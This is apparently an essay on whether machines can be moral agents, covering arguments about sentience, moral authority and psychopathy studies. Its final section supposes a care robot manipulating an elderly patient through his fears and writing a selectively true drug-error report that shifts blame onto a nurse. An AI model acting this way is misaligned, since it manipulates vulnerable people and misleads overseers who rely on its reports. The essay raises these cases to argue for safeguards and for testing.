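The disagreement is about whether a machine's internal states are beliefs and desires or only resemble them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. A functionalist would ask what more such a system needs in order to have intentions.

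Other researchers require less of a machine. A tester can check for moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense by changing the morally relevant considerations. Scheutz and Malle compare how people judge humans and robots, hoping to learn which requirements a robot must meet for people to accept it. A robot could pass both tests without meeting Purves and colleagues' requirements.

### Whether a machine must be able to suffer

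Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But Véliz doubts that it is responding to the person's reason, since it has never felt pain. Likewise, she argues, a robot that carries a stranger's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

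Véliz argues that moral agents govern themselves by reasons and are answerable for what they do. To be moved by a reason, she says, they must care about something, and to care about anything, they must be able to feel. On her view, a machine that feels nothing may have a list of "values" with a number for the importance of each, but it doesn't value them. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows other kinds of pain.

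Semler answers that there are two ways to have the concept of pain. People know from the inside how pain feels, and they know from the outside that it makes people cry out and want it to stop, and that causing it is usually wrong. A nurse who judges that a patient is in pain uses the outside concept, because she can't feel his pain. A nonconscious robot could have this concept and know what it ought to do about his pain.

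Semler uses a similar test for moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, someone must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and apply it to similar cases. None of this seems to require feelings. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly, and that an agent without them might need to compensate.

Stenseke presents a debate in which an enthusiastic builder proposes to give a robot something like pain. Sensors would detect damage, and the robot would learn to avoid whatever caused it. The robot might learn that a punch is bad for robots, but one with a steel face could learn that punches are harmless. It would still need to learn from people what a punch does to them, so its own sensors would not remove the need for a concept supplied from outside.

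In one of her two replies to functionalists, Véliz doubts that engineers will ever build a machine that fully matches human moral conduct, because its instructions will only be proxies for moral reasons. For example, a robot instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This is a good objection to simple instructions, but the errors of current language models don't clearly support her explanation. One model called it unreasonable to buy crisps that the buyer didn't know were mouldy. It had failed to use the information it had about the buyer's beliefs, and an ability to feel pain would not obviously have helped.

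Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that people who build and use harmful algorithms could escape responsibility if others blamed the algorithms. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, since the robot doesn't value freedom. Her reply gives a strong practical reason to hold developers and owners responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't be a moral agent, because several agents can share responsibility for one harm.

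In 2021 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that machines also lack a life that would give their moral claims authority. On his view, a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and how seriously others take what she says about it depends partly on how she has lived. When a doctor who has made a fatal mistake tells a young nurse that she will have to live with her own, the nurse may listen because of what the doctor has been through, but the same words would sound hollow coming from the care robot.

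A functionalist could reply that a robot can also have a history of keeping promises and admitting errors. Sparrow could answer that the robot had nothing to lose by doing so. But his argument applies to some of the robot's tasks much more than others. The robot needs no moral authority to report that a label was wrong or to predict that a nurse will be upset. It might need some to tell her that she ought to forgive herself, but its designers could leave that to the doctor.

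### Psychopathy as a test case

Psychopaths lack guilt and sympathy but often have normal or high intelligence, so they provide a partial test of Malle and Scheutz's view that moral judgement may not require emotion. Véliz writes that psychopaths know what others consider right and wrong and can report it, but have no moral convictions of their own. They are probably the clearest human example of representing a moral theory without endorsing it.

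Whether psychopaths also make normal moral judgments is less clear. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic prisoners didn't distinguish moral violations, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. They called both wrong even if no rule forbade them. But the prisoners may have condemned everything to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of these other people considered wrong regardless of the rules, so that condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as other prisoners did.

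Another study from 2012, by Liane Young and colleagues, did find a difference. Psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more permissible than other prisoners did. One explanation is that most people feel some aversion to a victim's suffering even when nobody meant to cause it, and that psychopaths feel less of this aversion. A robot without emotions might similarly be more lenient about accidents than the nurses around it, unless its designers made it give some weight to outcomes.

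These results partly support Malle and Scheutz. People can apparently learn to recognise moral wrongs with very little guilt or sympathy. But psychopaths can still feel some emotions, such as pleasure and anger. They have also grown up among people with ordinary moral feelings and could have learned the answers from them, as a language model may do. The results therefore don't show that a community without moral emotions would ever develop moral judgement.

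Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are moral agents. Semler discusses Elisa Aaltola's distinction between cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something of it oneself. Aaltola says psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people show the reverse pattern, and she infers that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fail to be moral agents for some other reason. Véliz sees a possible link with sentience, because psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous. This correlation doesn't show that feeling less pain makes people callous.

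Even if people don't need emotion to judge well, they may need it to behave well. A psychopath wants money and status as others do, but sympathy doesn't hold him back. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) consider it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that people rely on in moral decisions. A robot with no selfish desires might not need sympathy to restrain it. Ronald Arkin has suggested that military robots could behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't feel fear or frustration. But whether a robot behaves well depends on the goals that its designers give it or that it acquires in training, so it could recognise wrongdoing and still do it.

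### Using knowledge of minds against people

A machine can use the same knowledge to help or exploit people. Véliz describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. They look for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest post-traumatic stress. These programs probably rely on correlations and have no concept of desperation. A program that could also infer each person's fears and hopes could write a different advertisement for each of them.

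Suppose a hospital is short of beds and tells its care robot to encourage patients to leave. The robot correctly infers that an elderly man is afraid of being a burden to his daughter. It could use this to reassure him, or it could pressure him to leave by mentioning how tired she looked on her last visit. It understands him equally well in both cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people may treat a fluent chatbot as a friend or a trusted expert, which would make the pressure more effective.

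The robot could also misuse its knowledge of blame. Suppose it has given a patient the wrong drug and must report it. If it knows that people blame someone less for a harm she couldn't have prevented, it can emphasise a smudged label and leave out a warning it ignored. It can also mention that a nurse was in the room, so that readers will wonder why she didn't intervene. The robot could mislead readers like this even if every sentence were true, but a robot with no idea how people assign blame would be much less able to do so.

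Véliz cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Skill in reading minds also seems compatible with almost any goal. A designer who wants an honest robot therefore has to shape its goals as well as its understanding. The designer could give it a rule against exploiting people's fears, but the robot would need to recognise those fears to follow the rule. So some safeguards against manipulation may require the folk theory, even though it also makes manipulation easier.

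This is a reason to give a machine only as much of the folk theory as its task requires. An infusion pump can't frighten a patient into going home, and a robot that delivers meals doesn't need to know which patients are lonely. If a robot does need such knowledge, a tester should check its conduct separately from its judgement. She could ask it whether it is wrong to exploit the elderly man's fear, then put it in charge of the beds and see what it tells him.
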